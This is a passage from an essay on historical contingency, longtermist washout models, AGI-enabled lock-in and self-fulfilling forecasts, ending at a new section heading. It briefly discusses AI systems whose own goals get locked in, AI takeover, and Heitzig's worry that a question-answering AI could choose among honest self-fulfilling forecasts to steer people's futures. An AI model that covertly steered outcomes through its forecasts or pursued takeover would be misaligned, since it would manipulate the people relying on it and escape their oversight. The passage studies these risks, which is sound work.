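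In practice, people rarely know which rule applies, because a short run of draws is consistent with all three. Kenneth Arrow, in his *Foreword* to Arthur's collected papers, recalls that many development theorists of the 1950s recommended radical planning based on vague notions of increasing returns. They needed to know how strong the returns were and how far along the process was.

### Was the abolition of slavery bound to happen?

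Historians can observe only one run of history. The case that philosophers have argued about most is the abolition of slavery. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argued that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. According to the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, this was part of his case that people can change the long-run future. He thinks civilisation can still be shaped but will soon become fixed in whatever form we leave it.

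The main rival explanation is economic. In 1944, Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and because belief in free markets spread after American independence. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) reports that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, since the Atlantic slave economy stayed profitable well into the nineteenth century. The claim about free-market ideas has held up better. MacAskill credits the historian Seymour Drescher with the most convincing refutation of Williams, in a passage that *The Abolishment of Slavery and the British Empire* (2023) reproduces.

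MacAskill relies heavily on Christopher Brown, who told 80,000 Hours that nobody can prove whether abolition was avoidable, but that he thinks it was, and that it was even very unlikely. As far as Brown knows, no slave traders or slaveholding society ever announced that they wanted to stop. He compares slavery to fossil fuels, which people built a whole economy around and now find very hard to give up.

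The longer historical record partly supports him. Greek and Roman writers defended slavery, which suggests that other people had doubts about it. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish court debated whether the Crown could rightfully enslave Native Americans. Yet there was no organised movement to abolish slavery everywhere until the eighteenth century, so some two thousand years of moral unease had not been enough to produce one. This is good evidence that people weren't bound to end slavery just because it was wrong. But there were no industrial societies in that period, so the record is much weaker evidence about what such societies were bound to do, and it doesn't refute Figueroa and Fouka's argument that industry moved power towards supporters of abolition.

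MacAskill stresses the contingency of what abolitionists chose to do, while Brown stresses the contingency of the moment in which they acted. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the movement to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Wyman-McCarthy explains that the revolutionaries' talk of freedom made slavery a live political issue, and that losing the colonies made Britons ask what their empire was for. Abolition then became useful to various groups, such as evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their identity as a denomination.

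If abolition depended on the American War of Independence, which no abolitionist started, the outcome was open in 1760, but nobody could have planned it then. The Quaker Benjamin Lay saw slavery in Barbados in the 1720s and tried to turn other Quakers against it with theatrical protests. Most people treated him as an oddball, and the mass movement came decades later. The London activists who organised in the late 1780s had far more influence, mostly because the war had just unsettled people's views. Within a few years there were petitions from all over the country and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Even the activists couldn't have predicted how fast the movement would spread. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

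Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill gives the credit for abolition to people who changed moral opinion and neglects revolution, war and payoffs to slaveowners. Enslaved people in Haiti overthrew slavery in a revolution that began in 1791, and it took a civil war to end slavery in the United States. The more ways there were for slavery to end, the less likely it is that one campaign is the reason we live without it, though this doesn't make abolition inevitable.

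If the British campaign was decisive in 1833, its effect lasts only until slavery would have ended some other way. With a 1% chance of that each year, the chance that slavery would still be legal 193 years later without the campaign is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. At 0.1% a year, it is 82%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Ending slavery even ten years early was an enormous good, but how much the campaign affects the present depends on that rate.

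### Effects that later events cancel

A theorem cited by Page gives a general reason to expect effects to fade. It applies to processes that have a limited number of possible states, follow the same rules throughout and can get from any state to any other, even if only through a long and unlikely series of steps. The starting point of such a process makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run. If history is like this, the effects of everything anyone does eventually fade, and the only question is how quickly.

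In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) tried to measure how much this matters for longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He points out that some predictions about the far future are easy. For example, we can predict that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars a billion years from now. But like the melting ice in section 2, the number of stars is hard to change. Someone who shines a laser pointer at the sky can predict a difference they will make in a billion years, because some of the light will be travelling through a distant region that would otherwise have been without it. However, nobody cares where the light is, and we need to predict a difference that matters.

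In his main example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health or on reducing the risk that civilisation ends within the next thousand years. If the second option works, civilisation survives when it would otherwise have died out. But the effect may not last, because civilisation may perish later anyway, or another intelligent species might have taken its place if it had died out. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on the donation.

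Tarsney assumes that these events occur at a constant average rate of r per year, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). This plays the part of s, the share of an effect that lasts, in the formula for leverage in section 2. If the donation raises the chance of survival by p, and a surviving civilisation is worth v per year for as long as the Earth is habitable (T years), the expected value is

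p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* uses a deliberately low figure for p, the increase in the chance of survival from spending a million dollars. It assumes that if everyone spent all their working hours for a thousand years on survival, they could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. Those hours total 10¹⁶, and a million dollars buys about 20,000 of them, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The paper measures value in units of the good that the public health programme would do, about 10,000 healthy years of life. Civilisation on Earth is then worth about 600,000 units a year.

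If cancelling events come once in a million years on average, the donation is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 / 10⁻⁶ = 0.012 units, about 1% as much good as the health programme does. The donation would do more good than the programme only if r were below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or one event in about 80 million years.

The result is very different if people settle other stars. Tarsney then replaces v with vₑ + vₛ × n(t), where vₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, vₛ is the value produced around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t:

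p × ∫₀ᵀ (vₑ + vₛ × n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

T can now be much longer, since people no longer depend on the Earth. If settlers spread outwards at a steady speed, the volume of space they reach grows with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so while they are still spreading through our galaxy, making r ten times smaller makes the donation about ten thousand times more valuable. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. On these assumptions, the donation beats the health programme if r is below 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years.

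| Average time between cancelling events | Value if people stay on Earth (health programme = 1) | Value if people settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Since nobody knows r, it makes sense to average the results over its possible values, which strengthens the case for trying to influence the far future. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. The chance that an effect lasts a thousand years is then about 45%, because it has a 90% chance of lasting if r is the lower figure. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.6%. For the same reason, Tarsney finds that the donation is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme even if there is only a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and a one in a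 thousand chance that r is then no more than one in a million a year.

But then nearly all the donation's value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, in which the donation has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference. Tarsney worries that it is fanatical to let such tiny probabilities decide what to do. The worry is less serious if p is larger, and one estimate he cites implies that $1 million could reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten million.

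He also suspects that r is higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction. People can undo a reform, and if it fails now, they can try again later. If Parliament had voted against abolition in 1807, campaigners could have tried again in 1820 or 1850, whereas extinction is permanent. So someone who hopes to improve the character of a transition, rather than help humanity survive it, needs some reason to think that the effect won't fade as such effects usually do.

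### What can last a billion years?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we should give no weight to effects a billion or more years from now. One of his reasons is that we are clueless about which actions would help, which he illustrates with a deliberately absurd argument for starting a nuclear war. Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of dying out each century. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3%. Now suppose a nuclear war would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, but would frighten any survivors into being more careful, so that the risk falls to 1.9% per century. The chance of surviving 10,000 years would then be higher, at 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰, or 14.0%.

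Schwitzgebel doesn't want one. He argues that it is easy to invent a story about the distant future and attach numbers to it, and that we have no good way to tell which stories to believe. Another of his examples is a story in which humanity should peacefully die out now, before it ruins the planet for the descendants of dolphins.

But the calculation about war is flawed because it requires the survivors to remember their lesson for 10,000 years. If their fear wore off after a thousand years, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 12.7%, lower than without the war. People rarely stay frightened for that long, so the calculation is less plausible than the simple story in which a nuclear war is dangerous. Schwitzgebel is right that many stories about the far future are hard to compare, but that doesn't make them all equally plausible.

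He also argues that even if we knew which actions would help, their expected effect would be negligible. For an action today to produce more good lives in a billion years, an unbroken chain of events has to connect them. If the chain has an even chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving ten million centuries is a decimal point followed by about three million zeros. He then makes the much more favorable assumption that humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, has a 1% chance of nearly eliminating extinction risk and locking in good values, with only a 1% chance per million years of losing them afterwards. The chance of keeping them for a billion years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004%, which still has to be multiplied by the original 1%.

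The arithmetic is right, but Schwitzgebel and Tarsney disagree less than it seems. An even chance of failure each century is a rate of about 0.7% a year, which is about fifty times too high for Tarsney's donation to be the better choice. A 1% chance per million years is low enough, even if people never leave the Earth, provided they reach that stable state. The results differ because Schwitzgebel counts only what happens after the first billion years, while Tarsney counts everything after the first thousand. Tarsney thinks there is some reason to plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions. Schwitzgebel is happy to plan for about a thousand, and he supports much of what longtermists recommend, including work on the risks of AI.

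Both arguments depend on how quickly the effects of an action fade. If they keep fading at close to the rate seen in recorded history, almost nothing we do about a transition will matter in 10,000 years. The case for lasting influence therefore depends on the claim that this rate is about to fall.

### The reply from lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as becoming locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and the set of realistic possibilities is much smaller afterwards. The feature can still change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, that country's government might change many times over the following centuries, but the range of likely futures could still be much narrower than before.

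MacAskill notes that there is no sharp line between notable and ordinary uncertainty, so lock-in is a matter of degree. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he therefore sets out three conditions for an effect to escape washout. The first is that history could easily have gone another way. The second is that the effect is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. The third is that it changes how good we expect even the very distant future to be.

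MacAskill argues that civilisation may not always keep changing, even though it has changed constantly so far. A roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He thinks societies have kept changing for particular reasons, most of which advanced AI could remove.

One reason is that rulers have never been able to set up institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they are gone. A dominant power with AGI could train a system to understand and enforce a constitution, and give it control of the police and the army. It could keep copies in several places in case some were damaged, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

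Rulers also die, and their successors want different things. MacAskill imagines Stalin avoiding this by uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo and the army with copies. Ordinary citizens might change just as little. If most new minds are artificial, their designers can choose what those minds want, so a regime could create citizens who will never rebel and wouldn't need to spy on them. People may also learn to edit their own minds, and a zealot could use this to make sure he never doubts his beliefs again.

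The remaining sources of change come from outside. New inventions upset old regimes, but these inventions may run out once people have discovered nearly everything. Rivals conquer or compete with each other, but this could stop if one power dominated the world, or if defence became much easier than attack. Defence may be especially easy between star systems, in which case whoever claimed them first could keep them.

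None of this has to be in place at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity", and it is his best answer to Schwitzgebel's chain. Lasting a billion years takes ten million links if the chain can break every century, but only 27 if each period of security lasts twice as long as the one before. With a 95% chance of success at each of those 27 links, the whole chain has a 25% chance of holding.

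But with an 80% chance at each link, it holds only 0.2% of the time, and later links might be less reliable than earlier ones. Schwitzgebel suspects that a rigid system would cope badly with unforeseen dangers, and that creative, intelligent descendants wouldn't keep to our values. MacAskill can reply that an AI would adapt and that rulers would design their descendants. But an AI that can deal with anything new has to decide how old rules apply to situations nobody imagined when the rules were written, and with each decision it could drift from their original meaning. Reloading the original AI would help less and less, because it would have been trained on a world that no longer existed.

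MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In the urn where each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn, the first draw removes exactly a third of the variance in the final share. On his estimate, then, this century matters about as much as the first draw, and two thirds of the uncertainty will be settled later. He gives the estimate as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model.

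The figure also measures how much will be settled, not how much anyone can influence. The first draw from the urn is random, so people have leverage only if they can add a ball before it.

### What the reply assumes about AI

Most of this depends on forecasts about AI. MacAskill cites Metaculus for a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Many others share this premise. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 80% for a demanding definition, not far from the Metaculus figure for 2100.

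He also thinks it more likely than not that AGI would bring explosive technological progress. This premise is more doubtful, and it matters more, because explosive progress would turn one country's small lead into dominance and bring long lifespans, designed minds and space travel within decades instead of centuries. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society as slowly as earlier technologies did, would reject this premise. If they are right, people may still face lock-in eventually, but they would have much longer to see it coming and object.

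An AI that enforces a constitution must also reliably have the goals its makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. If developers never learn how, the AI's own goals may be locked in instead. MacAskill's remaining premise, that somebody would try to keep power permanently if they could, does not depend on forecasts. His examples include the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them and helped wipe out their religion.

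Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it pretty hand-wavy and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled much of that gap. But it treats whether very stable institutions are feasible, whether they are likely, and whether they would be good as three separate questions.

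### What to favour if lock-in is coming

If someone learns that the future will soon be locked in, they learn that their effects on it may last. This raises s but does not change q, the chance of pushing in the right direction. If q is below one half, greater confidence in lock-in is a reason not to intervene.

MacAskill argues that working to prevent extinction doesn't altogether avoid this difficulty, though many longtermists think it does because almost any future seems better than none. He thinks that if humanity died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation exists here. If these other civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction might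 be worth 75% less than it first appears, and less still if they would be better.

The same applies to a takeover by AI, which would probably leave a growing civilisation of machines. To call that a long-run disaster, we have to judge that the machines' civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill thinks most readers will make that judgement, and he sees no strong reason why people who can make it couldn't also compare two human futures.

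Foreseeing a long-run transition sometimes lets us shape it now. MacAskill gives several reasons to expect a worldwide dictatorship to go badly. People who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. People with different moral views also lose the chance to make bargains that would give each of them much of what they want. These reasons apply to many dictators in many circumstances, so they support trying to prevent a worldwide dictatorship even though nobody knows who the dictator would be. It is much harder to say whether governments should auction distant stars, let people claim whatever they reach first, or divide them up by some principle, although MacAskill thinks the choice could decide who holds power indefinitely.

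People who distrust their own judgement may want to prevent any lock-in and leave the decision to later generations. But preventing lock-in probably requires rules strong enough to stop everyone who wants it, and such rules would themselves be hard to reverse. MacAskill also acknowledges that refusing to entrench good values might look reckless, since a fascist regime could later take power and entrench its own.

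The history of slavery is still a good reason to keep as many options open as possible. If Britain's leaders in 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, they would have made slavery permanent, and most of them would have seen nothing wrong with that. The abolitionist Benjamin Lay would have been right to want to delay such a decision, but hardly anyone was listening to people like him.

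## Forecasts and warnings that change what they foretell

Benjamin Lay's warnings about slavery had little effect because so few people listened. When people do listen, a forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens next. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the outcome. It is self-fulfilling if the outcome becomes more likely, and self-defeating if it becomes less likely. Anyone who tries to shape a transition by warning about it is counting on people to react, so they need some idea of how people will react.

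### The bank run and the Oedipus effect

Robert Merton, the sociologist who thought multiple discovery was normal in science, also named the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a flourishing bank in 1932 and a false rumour that it can't pay its depositors. Everyone who believes the rumour rushes to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once.

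Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof of having been right, even when a rumour has ruined a bank that would otherwise have survived for years. In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that keeps it from coming true. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, doesn't affect its orbit.

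Merton's main subject was racism. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers who couldn't join a union accepted work from employers facing strikes, so the unionists helped create the behaviour they complained about. He had good evidence that exclusion came first, because Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions began to admit Black members. Such evidence is rare because the policy has to change before anyone can see whether the behaviour changes too.

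Popper wrote about the "Oedipus effect", which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists among the later names for Merton's idea. In the Greek story, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother. His parents abandon him as a baby to prevent this, so he grows up without knowing who they are and later kills his father, thinking him a stranger. Popper's term is slightly wider than Merton's, because it covers any influence a prediction has on the event, including preventing it. Unlike the depositors in the bank run, who were trying to save their own money, Oedipus's parents made the prophecy come true by trying to stop it.

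*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* sets out four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself. Someone must find it credible, someone must act on it, their action must be able to affect the outcome, and the predicted outcome must then occur. Suppose doctors expect a patient to die, so they stop treatment, and the patient dies. Perhaps the patient would have died anyway, and the prediction only changed how. The doctors can't tell from the death whether treatment would have saved the patient, so they can't learn from it.

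### When a public forecast can be correct

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that he was wrong in principle. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon about elections, where voters may join the side that is ahead or rally to the side that is behind.

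They distinguished a private forecast, which nobody else sees, from a public one. Suppose that publishing a probability p makes the true probability f(p). A public forecast is then correct if

p = f(p)

At least one correct forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that it never jumps. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so f(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0, and at most zero when p is 1. If it gets from one to the other without jumping, it has to equal zero somewhere on the way. (This is the intermediate value theorem. Forecasting several quantities at once takes a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

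A forecast of an epidemic can change the risk it predicts, because worried people take precautions. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the true risk f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. If the forecaster publishes 0.6, people take care and the risk drops to 0.3. If the forecaster then publishes 0.3, people relax and the risk rises to 0.45. Further corrections give 0.375, 0.4125 and so on, approaching 0.4, the only forecast that remains true after publication.

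A forecast of war between two armed rivals can raise the risk of war if each becomes more aggressive as war looks more likely. If publishing a probability p makes the actual probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, then publishing 0.2 raises the risk to 0.32, publishing 0.32 raises it to about 0.39, and further updates bring it closer to 0.5.

Finally, suppose a government ignores a danger until the published forecast reaches 0.5, then acts, cutting the risk from 0.6 to 0.1. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low, because the government does nothing and the risk stays at 0.6. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, the government acts and the risk falls to 0.1, so the forecast is too high. The function f(p) drops from 0.6 to 0.1 at p = 0.5 and never equals p, so no public forecast can be correct.

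| How people respond | f(p) | Risk if the forecaster publishes 0 | Correct public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| They take precautions | 0.6 − 0.5p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| They are provoked | 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| They act only at 0.5 or above | 0.6 below 0.5, then 0.1 | 0.6 | None |

Jumps like this are more likely when one person makes a yes-or-no decision, such as a president deciding whether to order an evacuation. In a large population, some people react to a 10% risk and others only to a 70% risk, so the total response changes gradually.

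The forecaster can still accurately tell this government that the risk is 60% if it does nothing and 10% if it acts. These are conditional forecasts, as defined in section 2, and they stay correct whatever the government decides.

Proving that a correct forecast exists doesn't help anybody find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster would have to know the whole of f, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half as many people take precautions against the epidemic, f becomes 0.6 − 0.25p and the correct forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.48. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

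### What a warning does to the risk

The slope of f measures the effect of a warning. In the epidemic example the slope is −0.5, so raising the published forecast by ten percentage points lowers the true risk by five. In the war example it is +0.6, so the same increase raises the true risk by six points. If people would respond to no forecast as they would to a forecast of zero, then publishing an accurate forecast reduces the risk of an epidemic from 60% to 40% but increases the risk of war from 20% to 50%.

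The slope also determines how much the correct forecast changes when the danger itself changes. If f(p) = a + bp, the correct forecast is a / (1 − b). If something unrelated to the forecast makes the danger worse and raises a by 0.1, the correct forecast rises by about 0.07 for the epidemic, because people take more precautions, but by 0.25 for the war, because each side's alarm increases the other's.

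A curved f can have several correct forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines the founder of a company asking how likely it is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 0.1 would prove correct because it scares investors away, and 0.9 would prove correct because it attracts them. A forecast of 0.8 would also be correct, but precariously. Heitzig argues that choosing between these numbers is a decision about the founder's future, even though each is an honest forecast. He worries that an AI system built only to answer questions could exploit this choice, so he proposes that it report a range fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. A human forecaster who could see all three answers could also have considerable influence over the company's future without publishing a false number.

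But forecasters often don't know whether the slope is positive or negative. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections and the price serves as a public forecast. A candidate whose price rises may attract donors and press coverage, but supporters may stay at home because they think their side has already won, or opponents may turn out in alarm. Donors and journalists also react to polls and debates, so researchers have not yet been able to isolate the market's own effect.

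Palacio-Vera suggests looking at how people respond to each other. Drivers want to avoid the road everyone else is taking, so a forecast of heavy traffic tends to defeat itself. But a forecast of a bank run tends to fulfil itself, because depositors want to withdraw their money if everyone else is withdrawing theirs. He finds that when nearly everybody behaves like the depositors, a public forecast can come true just because people fully believe it, even if nobody could have made a correct forecast in private.

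### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Computer scientists have recently begun studying the same problem, which they call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower may not repay and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower less able to repay. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the reverse, where customers change their finances to suit a lender's model until the model no longer works.

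Companies usually deal with such changes by retraining the model on new data, much as the epidemic forecaster kept correcting the published number. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles under certain conditions, one of which is that people don't respond too strongly to the model. It settles at what they call a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. In their biased-coin example, the stable point has the same form as a / (1 − b) above. They also define an optimal model, the one that does best when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. In the coin example, the stable and optimal models differ whenever the forecast has any effect.

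A forecaster can become more accurate in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means understanding the world better, and steering means pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Someone who sees only the forecaster's score can't tell which of the two improved it.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can be right on average however people respond. This holds even for the government that acts only at a forecast of 50%. Suppose the forecaster publishes 50% about 22% of the time and 49% the rest of the time. The average forecast and the average risk are then both about 49%. That risk is almost five times the 10% that would result from publishing 50% every time.

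In Perdomo's example, such a forecast can be as inaccurate as possible by another measure, the Brier score. He imagines an event whose true probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the published one. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a fraction more is right on average, but the event then happens about half the time and the expected Brier score is about 0.25. Someone who published 0% would score 0.01, because the event would then happen only one time in a hundred.

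Accurate forecasts can also hurt people directly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. Its staff build a model to predict who will live longest and reserve the therapy for those patients. People with fast-growing tumours generally die sooner, so they no longer get it. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped most.

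Suppose, to use invented numbers, that when everyone received the therapy, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived six months. If doctors then withhold it from patients with fast tumours, survival in that group falls to 20%. The gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 50, so the model now separates them better, and a hospital that checked only its accuracy would think it was working well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patients' outcomes.

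### Announcing a catastrophe to prevent it

The German philosopher Hans Jonas thought people who warn of disaster should hope to be wrong, because they warn in order to prevent it. He wrote that it is very unjust to mock them when nothing happens, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit". The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who takes up this idea, argues in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that lack of knowledge is seldom what stops people from acting. People knew about global warming for a quarter of a century and did little, because they couldn't believe what they knew.

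He illustrates this with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on mourning clothes and walks into the city. When people ask who has died, he says they have, and when they ask when it happened, he answers "tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that what Noah said will become false. Noah persuaded him by speaking of the flood as if it had already happened.

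Dupuy recognises that this is paradoxical. If the flood is certain, building an ark can't make the announcement false, and if it isn't certain, Noah has misled people. Someone who takes him literally may accept the idle argument from section 2 and do nothing. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) accuses the French writers known as collapsologists of encouraging this. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that globalised society was certain to collapse around 2030 and that people could hardly alter its course. Dupuy also complains that these writers credit him with the view, which he calls absurd, that we have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if we regard it as certain. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that people who are certain of war help cause it, while people who are certain of peace become careless and drift into war.

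Dupuy's own answer is close to the mathematics above. A prophet has to announce a future that people's reactions to the announcement will bring about, which he calls an endogenous fixed point. To prevent a catastrophe, the prophet should announce a future in which it very nearly happens, so that people stay frightened without losing hope. His example is the Cold War, when nuclear war almost began dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the former American defence secretary, concluded that the world had simply been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the close calls may have protected people by keeping them from growing complacent.

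Dupuy wants the remaining chance of catastrophe to be as small as possible. In the epidemic example, the correct forecast leaves it at 40%. To bring it down to 1%, the slope would have to be −59 instead of −0.5, so that a published risk of only 1% would lead people to cut the actual risk from 60% to 1%. Dupuy thinks people struggle to act even on dangers they know about, so they seem unlikely to react this strongly to such a small one.

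Conditional forecasts avoid the paradox. French drivers have long relied on a service that warns of traffic jams, and Dupuy accepts that it raises no logical difficulty, because it forecasts what the roads would be like if nobody changed their plans. He thinks such forecasts lack the force of prophecy. He may be right, but they have the advantage of remaining true even when people change their plans in response.

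A successful warning can still discredit the person who made it. If people act and the disaster doesn't happen, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so the warning looks just like one that was wrong. This makes the next warning less credible, whether or not the last one was any good. Jonas's remark can also excuse too much, since anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster. To tell whether they did, we need to know who changed their behaviour and whether that could have been enough to prevent it.

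### An American bomb, for fear of a German one

In the summer of 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the previous winter, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it began with only $6,000 and did little for two years. The American programme became serious in late 1941, after British scientists, who also feared a German bomb, reported that an atomic bomb was feasible.

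The German effort never came close to producing a bomb. In 1942 the army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Allied investigators found documents showing the lack of progress in late 1944, but the American project continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped its bombs on Japan. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

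Without the letter, the United States would probably still have built a bomb at about the same time, because the British report would have reached Washington anyway. The wider fear of a German bomb mattered much more. Without that fear, governments at war would have had little reason to spend so heavily on such an uncertain weapon, and the bomb would probably have arrived some years later.

Szilard warned of a German bomb that was never built, so this wasn't strictly a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he also feared what such weapons would do to the world, and he helped to build the reactor that made them possible. Like Oedipus's parents, he contributed to something close to the danger he was trying to prevent. The warning still wasn't a mistake, because nobody in 1939 knew that the Germans would fail, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been far worse than what happened.

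Keeping quiet had effects too. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on splitting uranium. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build its own.

### Russia's growth and the war of 1914

Before the First World War, German leaders foresaw that Russia would soon be too strong for them. Its economy was growing quickly, French loans were helping to pay for railways that would get its troops to the border faster, and it planned to finish a large expansion of its army by 1917. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany could still win a war but wouldn't be able to in two or three years. Moltke wanted a preventive war. In July, after a Bosnian Serb killed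 the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia, knowing that this might mean war with Russia.

A simple calculation shows why a forecast like this is dangerous. Suppose a government thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance of winning one later. Let victory and lasting peace each be worth 1, and defeat 0. Fighting now is worth 0.6. If the chance of a later war is p, waiting is worth (1 − p) + 0.2p, or 1 − 0.8p. Fighting now looks better whenever p is above 0.5. In the same circumstances, a government that puts the chance of a later war at 30% will therefore keep the peace for now, while one that puts it at 70% will attack at once and make war certain.

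Historians still disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war. Some think German leaders wanted to fight Russia and France while they could, and others think they gambled on a short war confined to the Balkans. Austria had its own reasons for attacking Serbia, and Russia chose to mobilise. If German leaders had been less afraid of 1917, they would have had less reason to take the risk in 1914, though another crisis might have led to war a few years later. They might also have found that a stronger Russia had no wish to attack them, but nobody could find out, because the strain of the war largely caused the Russian revolution in 1917.

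Merton had described the same pattern in general terms. Two countries that believe war is inevitable treat each other's defensive moves as offensive and build up weapons until war comes. In Schelling's story of the burglar, each man is more likely to shoot because the other might. The Germans had another reason to hurry, since they expected to be the weaker side if they waited.

### A warning that reached the wrong people

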